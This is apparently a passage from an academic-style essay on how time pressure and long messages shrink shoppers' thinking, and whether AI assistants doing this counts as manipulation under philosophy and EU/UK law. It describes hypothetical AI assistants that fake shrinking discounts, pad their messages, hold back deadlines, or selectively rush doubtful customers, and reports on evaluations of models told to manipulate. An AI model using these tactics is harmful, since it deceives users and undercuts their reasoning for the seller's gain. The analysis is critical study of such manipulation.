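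The attraction and compromise effects may need time because they depend on comparisons. A shopper may find it hard to weigh $40 against four more years of warranty, but she can easily see that $100 is less than $120 for the same warranty. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* that someone whose estimates of value are noisy does better on average if she also uses such easy comparisons, and that using them produces both effects. Their model predicts that the effects shrink under time pressure.

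Pettibone's students lost the bias when they were rushed, but they did not choose better. With two seconds to look, they picked the third option, which was plainly inferior, 19% of the time, compared with 6% after eight seconds. It had less influence on their choice between the other two partly because they had not noticed what was wrong with it.

Gaudeul and Crosetto (2019), in *Fast then Slow*, got a different result by tracking choices as people made them. Participants had to buy three litres of petrol from a budget of €5 and kept the change. They could revise their selection at any time and had an incentive to keep their best offer so far selected. The attraction effect appeared within the first few seconds and then faded. Some participants picked the offer that clearly beat another and stopped there, some compared prices from the start, and others began with the easy comparison and later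 corrected themselves. A small effect remained at the end only when the two main offers were equally cheap. The version later published in *Management Science* reports two experiments with the same rise and fall.

The two sets of results are compatible if the attraction effect grows as people notice that one option beats another, then shrinks as they work out which option is best. Pettibone's students had at most eight seconds and no objectively correct answer to find. If the effect does grow and then shrink, a countdown that cuts a choice from a minute to ten seconds might strengthen it, and one that leaves only two seconds might remove it.

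### Which defaults the evidence supports

The best experimental evidence that hurried people fall back on defaults is for preselected options, but it covers only time limits of about two seconds. The evidence that hurry makes people repeat what they did before is weaker, since the clearest result comes from a limit of less than half a second. A two-minute countdown on an online offer for a blender is sixty times as long as the limit in the donation experiments, so we can't assume that it would make a shopper accept whatever the website has ticked. Those experiments bear more directly on a voice assistant that announces "I'll add the warranty" and does so unless the user objects within two seconds.

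## How an AI system can reduce a person's budget

In the experiments described so far, a researcher set the deadline or assigned the second task. An AI system has to create hurry or distraction through its messages and the terms of its offers. In the anchoring model by Lieder and colleagues, the number of thinking steps a shopper takes depends on how much she loses by taking each one. An assistant can therefore cut her thinking short by making her believe that another step would lose her a lot, by making that loss real, or by making each step slower.

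Suppose again that she starts from a crossed-out price of $120, her evidence supports a fair price of $60, and each step removes a fifth of the remaining bias. If the assistant leaves her alone, each step costs her $1. It might instead tell her falsely that the discount is shrinking, so that she thinks each step costs $4. It might actually shrink the discount, so that each step does cost $4. Or it might send long messages she has to read while thinking, so that each step takes twice as long and costs $2 of her time.

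| What the assistant does | Steps she takes | Her average estimate | Cost of her steps plus remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 11.6 | $64.50 | $16 |
| Falsely claims that the discount is shrinking | 5.4 | $78 | $23 |
| Really shrinks the discount | 5.4 | $78 | $40 |
| Sends long messages | 8.5 | $69 | $26 |

The false claim and the real penalty lead to the same estimate, so nobody could tell from her estimate alone which one she faced. By this measure the false claim does her less harm, because she still loses little by taking time to think. But she would think for longer if she knew the claim was false, whereas with the real penalty she is already doing the best she can.

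A strict deadline limits how many steps a shopper can take. At five seconds per step, a shopper with one minute takes 12 steps and arrives at about $64 on average. If long messages slow her to ten seconds per step, she takes six and arrives at about $76. A typical shopper would then buy the blender at a sale price of $70, though she would not have bought it with only the deadline or only the long messages.

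An assistant can also choose the anchor or the default, which determines the direction in which a person errs when she stops thinking early. This choice doesn't change how much effort her thinking takes or how fast she thinks.

### False deadlines in online shops

Online shops used false deadlines long before chatbots could. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a survey of about 11,000 shopping websites, found countdown timers or limited-time messages on 437 of them. It identified 157 deceptive timers on 140 sites, so about a third of those 437 sites had at least one. Shops also used another 88 messages with vague wording, such as an offer ending "soon", and no end date.

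European regulators have found false deadlines more often, though they checked far fewer shops. In the European Commission's *Consumer protection* (2023), 148 of 399 online shops used at least one of three types of manipulative design. Ecommerce News' *40% online shops mislead customers* reports that 42 of the shops, or about 11%, had timers with false deadlines. The European Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026) reports that 18% of 314 traders checked during the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales used pressure selling, such as countdown timers or claims that a product was running out. More than half of these cases were misleading. We can't infer a trend from these figures, because the surveys chose their shops differently and the later one counts false claims of scarcity together with false deadlines.

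Large companies also use such timers. *Shein accused of breaking EU law with manipulative sales tactics* (Armangau, 2025) reports that EU investigators found that countdown timers on Shein's site kept resetting.

These surveys measure how common false deadlines are, but not how they affect shoppers. A shopper who believes a false deadline will probably think as briefly as she would under a real one, while a shopper who has seen the timer reset may ignore it. We can therefore apply findings from experiments with real deadlines only to people who believe the false ones.

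### Offers that really expire

The bus experiments are the best evidence that a real penalty on time can work, because people made less use of what they knew when they lost points for each second. But sellers more often set a time limit. Sugden, Wang and Zizzo (2019), in *Take it or leave it*, tested such limits in a simulated market. In each of 30 rounds, participants had a budget to buy a product and kept whatever they didn't spend. Six prices appeared one after another and stayed available until the round ended, except that in half of the rounds one of the first three expired after 4 or 12 seconds, when the next price appeared.

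In Sugden and colleagues' first experiment, 209 people accepted fewer of the expiring offers when they had less time, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. When accepting an offer and continuing to search were worth the same on average, people accepted 55% of offers when they had 4 seconds to decide and 69% when they had 12 seconds.

The voting model instead predicts that hurried people will accept more bad offers and reject more good ones, so their choices should depend less on the value of the offer. But the choices were about equally scattered under both time limits, and people rarely bought at a price when a lower one was available (1.7% of the time in both cases).

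The 4-second limit does not seem to have reduced people's inference budget much, perhaps because 4 seconds was enough time to decide. When people had 12 seconds, 63% of their decisions to accept took less than 4. They later made equivalent choices between lotteries without a time limit, and these mostly agreed with their choices in the market. Even for the hardest choices, agreement was just under 70%, close to the 70% to 82% in earlier experiments where people answered the same question about lotteries twice.

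A second experiment, with 136 people, tried five time limits.

| Time to decide | Offers accepted when accepting and searching were worth the same |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 32% |
| 4 seconds | 52% |
| 8 seconds | 55% |
| 12 seconds | 70% |
| 18 seconds | 61% |

With a 2-second limit, many people apparently ran out of time before deciding. The experiment counted not answering as a rejection by default, so the short limit reduced sales. In the donation experiments by White and colleagues, a limit of the same length made people keep whichever option the form had preselected. A seller can profit from such a limit only if not answering counts as accepting the offer.

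Other experiments give mixed results on whether expiring offers attract buyers. Sugden and colleagues describe one by Huck and Wallace in which people accepted such offers too readily, although many seem not to have realised that the same shop might later charge less. In another, by Brown, Viriyavipart and Wang, buyers turned down expiring offers they should have accepted, especially if they did badly on a test of reflective thinking. In a third, by Lau, Bearden and Tsetlin, people could punish whoever made them an offer, and tended to punish those who set a deadline.

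In a statement published by the University of East Anglia, Sugden says that firms benefit from expiring offers mainly because buyers can't compare them with other offers, not because hurry makes buyers less rational. If he is right, an expiring offer mostly limits a shopper's evidence. An assistant that promises a price only until the end of the chat would keep even a perfect reasoner from checking other shops, and more time to think within the chat would not help her.

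### Anchors and defaults in the same shops

Sellers who hurry their customers often control the anchor and the default as well. In its 2026 check, the European Commission found that 34% of traders displayed price comparisons, and 60% of those did not clearly explain where the reference prices came from. It also found that 36% of traders tried to add optional items to customers' baskets, and 40% of those did so without clearly asking for consent. The Commission doesn't report how many traders combined these techniques with a countdown, the combination that matters most in the models.

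A shopping assistant could mention the old price, announce a deadline, and say it will include the warranty unless the user objects, all in one message. But if the user has two minutes to answer, the experiments reviewed earlier give little reason to expect the deadline to make the old price or the added warranty more effective.

### Long and dense messages

A chatbot can write several hundred words in a second, far faster than a user can think them through. Two studies of political persuasion suggest that the amount of information matters, though neither was designed to test whether it overloads people.

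In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study led by Kobi Hackenburg, chatbots argued for political positions under randomly assigned instructions. The researchers counted the chatbot's claims in each conversation and compared the count with people's attitudes afterwards. Instructions that led to more claims also tended to be more persuasive, but the methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between participants explain the differences in persuasion, but instructions that produce more claims can also change which arguments a chatbot uses and how it presents them.

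Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of text more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included elite competitive debaters, who averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per message. The AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. In one condition, the researchers limited the AI systems to about 55 words per message and made them wait 92 seconds on average before replying.

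| | Unrestricted AI | Restricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 |
| Delay before each reply | Under 1 second | 92 seconds |
| Factual claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 |

The unrestricted systems moved people's ratings 4.2 points further than the restricted ones. They also did 4.1 points better than debaters who had practised against the AI, while the restricted systems tied with those debaters.

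This could mean that the longer messages overloaded people, but more claims can also persuade by providing more evidence. A shopper who reads ten complaints about a blender should be more worried than one who reads three, however long she thinks about them. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the restriction removed about two thirds of the claims and also added almost ten minutes of waiting to each conversation, which gave people time to think of objections. A test would have to vary the number of claims and the delay separately.

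Other results from the same study don't settle the question either. When the researchers restricted the AI systems, people's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation or felt understood. This fits the idea that the claims worked as evidence. However, inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people who heard more of them were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner was making things up. People may have been too overloaded to check the claims, but someone who has no way of checking a claim may count it as evidence even if she thinks about it carefully.

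Hackenburg and colleagues say their data do not explain why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim might add a little persuasion, a longer list might be more likely to contain an argument that appeals to a particular person, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. They also suggest that long, fast messages may leave people less opportunity to think of counterarguments.

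That last possibility is the closest to a reduced inference budget. According to earlier research, opinions that people change without much thought tend to change back sooner. If the AI systems persuaded by overloading people, their influence should therefore have faded faster than that of the human persuaders. When the researchers asked participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect, which counts slightly against overload. But the remaining human effect was too small to distinguish from zero, and AI and human persuaders differ in more than the length and speed of their messages.

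The sampling models also don't clearly predict that overload helps a persuader. If a person starts from her old opinion and adjusts it as she works through the arguments, slowing her down should keep her closer to that opinion, so dense messages should persuade her less. Overload would help the persuader only if accepting a claim took less effort than finding fault with it, so that she ran out of attention after taking in the claims but before objecting. Participants in this study could also have made up for slower thinking by taking longer to reply, because a conversation ended automatically only after four minutes of inactivity.

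### Evaluations that look for urgency

AI developers have begun to check whether their models put pressure on users. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some chatted with the model, which secretly tried to persuade them of one side, while others read cards that favoured one side. The researchers instructed one version of the model to use manipulative tactics. They gave another version only the goal of persuading people and an instruction not to deceive anyone.

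In the conversations about policy, a second language model checked every reply for eight manipulative tactics, including false urgency or scarcity. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and blaming or disparaging another group. Because these rates cover all eight tactics, they only set an upper limit on how often the model used false urgency. They are also rough, since the checker's labels matched those of experts on about 95% of clear cases but matched those of human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult ones.

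Instructing the model to manipulate did not make it noticeably more persuasive about policy. Among people who initially disagreed with the side it was promoting, about 49% changed sides after talking to the model told to manipulate and 46% after talking to the model given only a goal, a difference well within chance. Of those who read the cards, 31% changed sides. Akbulut and colleagues also found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more. They don't discuss a separate result for urgency. Political opinions may be a poor test of it, since people seldom have a reason to decide on a policy within two minutes, and a deadline is more useful to an assistant that sells something.

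Neither Akbulut and colleagues nor Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how many samples or steps people took before they answered, so their studies show that AI systems can change people's minds, but not that they do so by reducing anyone's inference budget. A check for manipulative wording could also miss some ways of reducing the budget. A reply with dozens of accurate claims and no mention of time would pass, even if it left the user too little attention to think of any objection.

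## Whether cutting someone's budget is manipulation

A salesperson who shows a customer a test report gives her a reason to buy. One who keeps talking until she is too tired to argue does not. A common view in philosophy is that this difference explains what is wrong with manipulation: persuasion engages a person's ability to reason, while manipulation bypasses or undermines it. The view suggests a short argument against AI systems that hurry or overload people:

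1. Changing a belief by means other than evidence or reasons is manipulation.
2. Cutting a person's inference budget changes her belief while her evidence stays the same.
3. So an AI system that cuts a person's budget manipulates her.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but neither premise is true as it stands.

### Every message takes time

A shopper who spends thirty seconds reading a blender's guarantee has thirty seconds less to think about whether she needs a blender. Even a neutral question, such as whether the motor is loud, can shift her judgment by bringing that possibility to mind before others. If the first premise were strictly true, speaking to anyone would always involve manipulating them a little.

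Under this premise, some good advice would also count as manipulation. Suppose a friend tells the shopper to sleep on it, and she then draws nine samples instead of one. In the voting model, her chance of buying the bad blender falls from 30% to about 10%, although her friend has told her nothing about blenders. He has changed her mind by means other than evidence, but few people would call this manipulation.

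So the first premise needs a further condition that a manipulative countdown meets and the friend's advice does not. The condition might be that the countdown is false, that it leaves the shopper with a worse judgment or one she would not have reached after a normal amount of thought, or that the retailer had a bad reason for using it.

### What a deadline tells people

The second premise is false for part of a deadline's effect because a deadline can itself be evidence. "Ends in two minutes" may suggest that many other customers want the blender. Suppose a perfect reasoner would therefore put the chance that the blender lasts at 35% instead of 30%. A shopper who counts nine samples as votes then buys it 17% of the time instead of 10%. If the deadline also leaves her time for only one sample, she buys it 35% of the time. About 7 points of this 25-point increase come from the evidence. The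 other 18 or so come from the smaller budget, and the second premise is true only of those.

The claim that time pressure cuts a person's thinking budget is also empirical, and the experiments reviewed earlier support it better for per-second charges and two-second limits than for longer deadlines. If a two-minute countdown doesn't reduce a shopper's thinking budget, a seller who hoped to rush her has at most attempted to manipulate her.

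Even a real cut leaves many choices unchanged. Suppose 100 shoppers would each have drawn nine samples for the bad blender but instead act on the first one. On average, 24 buy it when they would have declined, 4 decline it when they would have bought, and 72 choose as they would have anyway. Nobody, including the shopper, can tell which group she belongs to. The premise would therefore be more accurate if it said that a smaller budget changes how likely a person is to reach a given judgment.

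### Four standards

The possible conditions on the first premise lead to four standards for deciding when pressure is manipulative.

By the truth standard, pressure is manipulative if it depends on a false statement. This is the easiest standard to apply, because anyone can wait for a countdown to end and see whether the price changes.

By the accuracy standard, pressure is manipulative if it leaves a person's judgment further from the exact posterior than it would otherwise have been. The friend's advice is not manipulative by this standard, because it brings the shopper's judgment closer. But people seldom know the exact posterior outside worked examples.

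Under the reference standard, pressure on a person is manipulative if she would have judged the same evidence differently with a reference budget that represents a normal amount of thinking.

Under the care standard, pressure is manipulative if the system chose it because of its effect on the person's judgment, or chose it without care for her reasoning.

Most philosophical definitions of manipulation come closest to the care standard, though they disagree about what the manipulator has to be doing. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Robert Noggle's account as the most influential. Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. On this account, a retailer who thinks buyers ought to compare prices, and starts a timer to stop them, is manipulating them even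 if comparing prices would have wasted their time. A retailer who sincerely believes that quick decisions are better, and hurries customers for their own good, is not manipulating them.

Some manipulation involves no trick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists ten tactics that a hypothetical man, Irving, might use to get a woman, Tonya, to do one thing rather than another. He might heighten a fear she already has, make her doubt her own judgment, or nag her. If he nags her, Tonya can see what he is doing. Nagging is also the tactic on the list most like cutting someone's budget, because it makes holding out against him more tiring.

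This is a problem for definitions that require secrecy. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They argue that it can cost people money but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy. A countdown timer is in plain view, but the shopper may not notice that she is thinking less, so whether the countdown is covert depends on what has to be hidden. White and colleagues found that short decision times made people more likely to follow a preselected option even when they were unaware of the time limit, so this kind of influence can escape notice.

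In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation is sometimes overt, and that its distinguishing feature is carelessness. He later renamed this the indifference view because "careless" made people think of someone lazy rather than a clever schemer (*Rethinking Manipulation*). On this view, a manipulator chooses a method without aiming to reveal reasons to the other person. Klenk's example is someone who shares fake news to show which group she belongs to, without caring whether it is true. A retailer who picks a countdown only because it increases sales is indifferent in the same way, even if the timer is large, red and accurate.

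People have motives, but it is less obvious what it means for an AI system to choose pressure because of its effect. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) addresses this and describes manipulation along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence a person if doing so would help it achieve its objective. Carroll and colleagues suggest testing for this with a causal influence diagram, a chart of which variables affect which others. For a shopping assistant rewarded for each sale, the chart would show the countdown affecting the number of samples a customer draws, which affects the purchase and so the reward. Whether hurrying customers increases sales depends on which ones the assistant can hurry. Suppose half of its customers are considering the bad blender and half the good one, and all would otherwise draw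 nine samples. If the assistant hurries everyone down to one sample, sales stay at 50 per 100 customers. If it hurries only those considering the bad blender, sales rise to 60. An assistant that can recognise when the case for buying is weak therefore has an incentive to hurry people selectively.

In this framework, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective, so intent does not require human-like thought. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes this definition when it applies the framework to European law. The definition separates manipulation from accidents. An assistant that shows a timer whenever a customer opens the negative reviews may well intend to cut short the customer's doubts, whereas one that shows it at random does not. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, by contrast,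 recognises influence that is neither accidental nor intended, and counts recommender systems and generative AI among its possible sources.

Covertness is a useful warning sign because more covert influence is usually more manipulative, but *Strengthening the EU AI Act* cautions that relying on covertness can backfire. Harm is a separate dimension, so pressure can be manipulative in its incentives and intent even if it hurts nobody.

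### The standards applied to six cases

The table shows how six cases of pressure fare by each standard. "Fails" means the pressure counts as manipulation by that standard, assuming it reduces the person's budget.

| Case | Truth | Accuracy | Reference | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True fire alarm | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| False countdown | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| True deadline disclosed late | Passes | Fails | Fails | Depends on why it came late |
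| Accurate but exhausting document | Passes | Depends on which evidence counts | Fails if more time would have changed the reader's mind | Depends on why it is so long |
| User who asks for speed | Passes | Fails | Passes if her request sets the reference | Passes |
| Pressure that happens to improve a choice | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Choosing pressure for its effect isn't enough to make it manipulative, since fire alarms are meant to stop people deliberating and they aren't manipulative. An alarm passes the care standard only if we read that standard as Klenk would: people install alarms because a fire is a good reason to hurry, and everyone who hears the noise learns that there is a fire. With more time to think, people would still leave, but someone might pick a better exit. Under the accuracy and reference standards, we can therefore judge the alarm's effect on the decision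 to leave differently from its effect on the choice of exit.

The false countdown fails every standard, but a countdown can fail the truth standard without being manipulative. A timer that restarts because of a software fault shows a false deadline, but nobody has used it to influence anyone. If the retailer learns of the fault and doesn't fix it because sales are up, the timer also fails the care standard.

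In the late-deadline case, suppose an assistant has known throughout a twenty-minute chat that an offer ends at noon, but first mentions it at 11:58. Everything it says is true, but with twenty minutes' notice the shopper could have skipped the questions about colour and compared two models. If the assistant waited in order to rush her, it manipulated her. If nothing in its design accounts for whether customers have time to decide, it was indifferent in Klenk's sense. If the retailer didn't tell the assistant about the deadline until 11:58, the assistant did nothing wrong.

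An exhausting document is hard to judge because it adds evidence while using up attention. Suppose an assistant answers a question about a phone contract with sixty accurate pages, and the customer absorbs a third of them before giving up. She may be far from the conclusion that all sixty pages support, but closer to the truth than if she had read nothing. The verdict under the accuracy standard depends on whether we count the evidence she received or only the evidence she absorbed. The care standard is hard to apply in practice because a conscientious adviser and one who wants to hide a cancellation fee on page 41 might send the same document, so nobody can tell from the text alone whether it is manipulative.

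The accuracy standard gives the wrong answer when a user asks for speed. Someone who asks for a one-line recommendation because she has a train to catch will probably judge less accurately than she would with an hour to spare. But she has chosen how to use her time, and an assistant that insisted on a long discussion would override that choice.

The last case uses the overpriced warranty from the Bayesian sampler example. With the weak prior that best fitted British texts, a shopper buys the warranty by mistake less often when she draws two samples than when she draws ten. So an assistant that tries to exploit her by hurrying her with a true deadline, hoping to sell more warranties, accidentally makes her less likely to buy one by mistake. Whether this helps her also depends on what we measure, because cutting her samples from ten to two moves her average estimate of the risk from 12% to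 18.5%, further from the correct 10%.

The care standard gives the most plausible answers about whether the system manipulated someone, as long as we read it in a way that doesn't count the fire alarm as manipulation. But it doesn't show whether the pressure had any effect. For that we need the reference standard, which measures how far a person's judgment changed but not whether anyone is to blame. A regulator needs to know the reasons for the pressure to punish manipulation, and its effect to compensate shoppers.

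### Reasoning well from a lie

Resource-rationality can explain what goes wrong when a person stops thinking too soon. In the anchoring model, a shopper who wrongly believes that the discount is shrinking thinks for the right amount of time, given that belief. Her only mistake was to trust the assistant. If someone corrects her before she starts thinking it over, she takes as long as she would have if the assistant had said nothing.

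When an assistant overloads a shopper with long messages, each step of thinking really does take her more effort, but nobody has lied to her. She makes the best use of her time and has no false belief to correct, and telling her that the messages are long would not shorten them.

Both shoppers are resource-rational, so we can't determine whether someone has been manipulated by asking whether she used her time well. Neither case fits neatly with the idea that manipulation undermines a person's reasoning, because each shopper reasons well under the conditions as she understands them. The assistant deceives one shopper about those conditions and makes them worse for the other.

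A rule requiring honest deadlines would fully protect a shopper deceived by a false deadline, but not one who is overloaded or one whose discount really shrinks by the minute. A rule against making thinking harder would be far too broad, because it would also cover a teacher who assigns a difficult text. The teacher accepts the difficulty because the text is worth understanding, whereas a seller who pads his messages may gain only if the customer gives up.

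### Who sets the reference budget

The reference standard depends on how much thinking counts as normal. If we assumed an unlimited budget, we would be comparing people's judgments with the exact posterior, and almost all of them would fall short.

A more modest standard is how much most people think in the same situation when nobody hurries them. Researchers could estimate this by giving some users a version of the assistant without the countdown. But if most shops use countdowns, people may get used to buying quickly and do so even in shops without them. The standard would then detect less of the pressure as countdowns became more common.

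It would be better to start from the amount of thinking the person would choose to do if she knew the true value of her time and the system had not made thinking harder or delay more expensive. This is her reference budget. In the blender example, it is the 11.6 steps she takes when the assistant leaves her alone. The false claim, the shrinking discount and the long messages all leave her with fewer. In a fire, delay is dangerous whether or not an alarm rings, so the reference budget is already small and the alarm does not reduce it. The person with a train to catch sets her own reference budget by asking for a quick answer.

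When we set the reference budget, we have to leave out the penalties that the system adds for thinking longer. Otherwise, a retailer could justify any amount of pressure by making the penalty real. But some sellers have honest reasons for a deadline, such as a theatre that holds a seat for only ten minutes because other people want it. We should therefore leave out only the penalties that the seller would not have imposed if hurrying customers brought no advantage. Deciding which ones those are requires considering the seller's reasons, so the reference standard partly depends on the care standard.

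A sceptic might object that people never think at length anyway. Vul and colleagues inferred that people often act on one or a few samples, and most buyers in Sugden and colleagues' market accepted expiring offers well before the time ran out. If a shopper would draw only one sample even with all afternoon to decide, a countdown that leaves time for one sample does not reduce how much she thinks.

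The objection is correct for that shopper, and applying the reference standard leads to the same answer. But averages can hide the effect on people who would have thought for longer. Suppose 80 in 100 shoppers always act on one sample, and the other 20 would draw nine if they had time. Then 26 in 100 buy the bad blender without a countdown, and 30 do with a countdown that leaves everyone time for only one sample. That increase of 4 in 100 comes entirely from the careful shoppers, whose chance of buying triples from 10% to 30%.

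Even a small budget can be cut. A shopper who goes from three samples to one becomes more likely to buy the bad blender, and a shopper who goes from one to none ends up with the default. Most people's habit of thinking briefly is a reason to choose a modest reference budget, but we still need one.

### What the law forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and if it leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

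The Act's condition that people take decisions they would not otherwise have taken resembles the reference standard, but the Act does not specify how much thinking the comparison should assume. The word "purposefully" suggests the care standard, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which predates the final text, proposed interpreting the word through incentives, intent and covertness. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. An assistant that learned from sales data to hurry doubtful customers could therefore fall under the ban even if nobody at the company planned it.

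The requirement of significant harm probably excludes the blender, though perhaps not a loan that someone accepts in a hurry. The bans are deliberately narrow. The European Commission's draft guidelines (2025) explain that the Act reserves them for practices that pose unacceptable risks to fundamental rights and EU values. The final version, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, dates from July 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the target of Article 5(1)(a) as subtle manipulation that a person doesn't notice. That description fits a gradual overload better than a visible timer, although a false timer might still count as a deceptive technique.

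Consumer law deals with countdowns more directly. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans traders from falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time in order to get an immediate decision and deprive consumers of the time to make an informed choice. The rule refers to the trader's purpose and the consumer's lost time, but it is mainly a truth standard because it applies only to false claims. A genuine two-minute offer doesn't breach it, however much it hurries people.

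British law has had a similar ban since 2008. The original version covered false claims that a product was available for a "very limited time" (DLA Piper, *CMA secures undertakings from Wowcher in dark patterns investigation*). The current version, in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, covers false claims of a "limited time" (BCLP, *CMA Uses New Consumer Powers To Fine Firms £6 Million*, 2026). The change may make it easier to act against offers that supposedly last a whole day.

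In October 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined the furniture retailer Wayfair £4.8 million over such offers. Many products in Wayfair's 24-hour "Flash Deals" stayed at the same price or became cheaper after the deadline. The CMA also fined Appliances Direct £1.2 million, partly for countdown banners advertising discount codes that reappeared over many days and partly for signing customers up to paid extras automatically. In May, the High Court had confirmed that the mattress company Emma Sleep broke the law. According to Mondaq's *CMA Consumer Protection Enforcement In 2026* (2026), the company promised to stop using misleading timers and to avoid "limited time" promotions when similar deals continue afterwards.

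Investigators could show that these time limits were false by comparing each deadline with what happened after it, without having to show that anyone had thought less because of it. Compensation is harder to work out, because an unwanted installation fee appears on a receipt but there is no record of the thinking a customer skipped. The CMA ordered Appliances Direct to refund about £432,000 to customers the company had signed up for extras, but it ordered no refunds from Wayfair. BCLP suggests that this may be because the harm from false time limits is difficult to quantify.

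Other parts of EU consumer law cover more than whether a trader's statements are true. In November 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would replace the 2005 directive and restate most of its rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), accurate information can still be misleading under these rules if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and change their decision. The same applies when a trader supplies important information unclearly or too late, which could cover the deadline disclosed at 11:58 and the fee on page 41. These rules resemble the reference standard, with the average consumer's decision as the point of comparison. A more general rule against unfair practices combines this comparison with something close to the care standard. It applies when a trader falls short of the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect, and the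 practice is likely to materially distort their behaviour.

In the explanatory text to its proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Commission says that the existing framework predates the attention economy and personalised selling. The proposal would therefore add rules against dark patterns, which are interface designs that deceive or manipulate people, and would treat a list of them as unfair in all circumstances. According to the National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, a breach of the new digital rules would be unfair in itself, so an authority would not have to show that it was likely to distort the average consumer's decision. For the listed practices, regulators would no longer need to estimate what people would have done with more time.

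Before the Digital Fairness Act was proposed, one open question was how it would treat true urgency. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* lists pressure through countdown timers, even when the offer really is limited, among the practices under consideration in the Commission's consultation. According to Mediafax's *Abonamente greu de anulat, reduceri false și notificări înșelătoare*, a draft leaked shortly before publication listed false or unqualified claims about availability, along with repeated warnings of low stock during checkout and repeated pressure to change a choice already made. Repetition can make a decision more tiring even if every warning is true, so a ban on it would go beyond the truth standard and cover some ways of overloading people.

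A single true deadline seems likely to remain legal. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) says that the proposal would regulate countdown timers, but that businesses with honest messages about scarcity have little to fear. The proposal also covers AI shopping agents that make contracts for consumers. A consumer could decide which purchases to confirm herself. The agent's provider would also have to disclose any payment from the trader, so she would know whether the agent had an incentive to hurry her. Carroll and colleagues' framework requires an observer to find this out, among other things.

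None of this is law yet. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome many of the Act's ideas but question its scope and coherence. They also say further study is needed on whether it protects consumers well enough from AI agents. In Britain, Slaughter and May's *CMA Announces Three More Consumer Protection Settlements* (2026) reports that the CMA has made AI products one of its new priorities.

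The proposal's rules on evidence may matter as much as its list of banned designs when an AI system hurries people without lying. Under Article 34, as Legal 500 describes it, a court or regulator could require a business to provide evidence of how a practice is designed, works and affects consumers. The care standard requires showing why an assistant puts pressure on people, and evidence about the design could do that. Evidence about the effects could show whether people would otherwise have chosen differently. A business that refused to provide the evidence would risk having the refusal count against it.

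## How a reduced budget could be detected

A retailer that had to prove its countdown doesn't stop customers from thinking couldn't observe their thinking directly, so it would have to look for signs in their behaviour. Sampling models suggest that people with a smaller budget should answer faster, tend to vary more when they answer the same question again, and give probabilities that are closer to 50% and less consistent with each other.

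Speed is the easiest of these to record, but people also answer faster when a choice is clear-cut. In the 2023 model by Zhu and colleagues, someone who waits for a lead of three votes needs nine samples on average when her posterior is 50%, but fewer than four when it is 90%. To use closeness to 50%, an observer would need to know the correct probability, which is seldom possible outside the laboratory. Checking whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other doesn't require knowing the correct probability.

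### Probabilities that do not add up

Suppose a shopper estimates three probabilities: that the blender's motor will fail but its blade won't, that the blade will fail, and that at least one of them will fail. Whatever she knows about blenders, the first two should add up to the third. In symbols,

P(A and not B) + P(B) − P(A or B) = 0.

In the Bayesian sampler, the average estimate of a probability p is (1 − 2d) · p + d, where d = b / (N + 2b). In the sum above, the terms containing p cancel, but adding two estimates and subtracting one leaves an average gap of d. When b is 1, that gap is 1/12 (about 8 percentage points) for ten samples and 1/4 (25 points) for two.

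| | Correct value | Average estimate, 10 samples | Average estimate, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor fails, blade doesn't | 20% | 25% | 35% |
| Blade fails | 30% | 33% | 40% |
| At least one fails | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gap | 0 | 8 points | 25 points |

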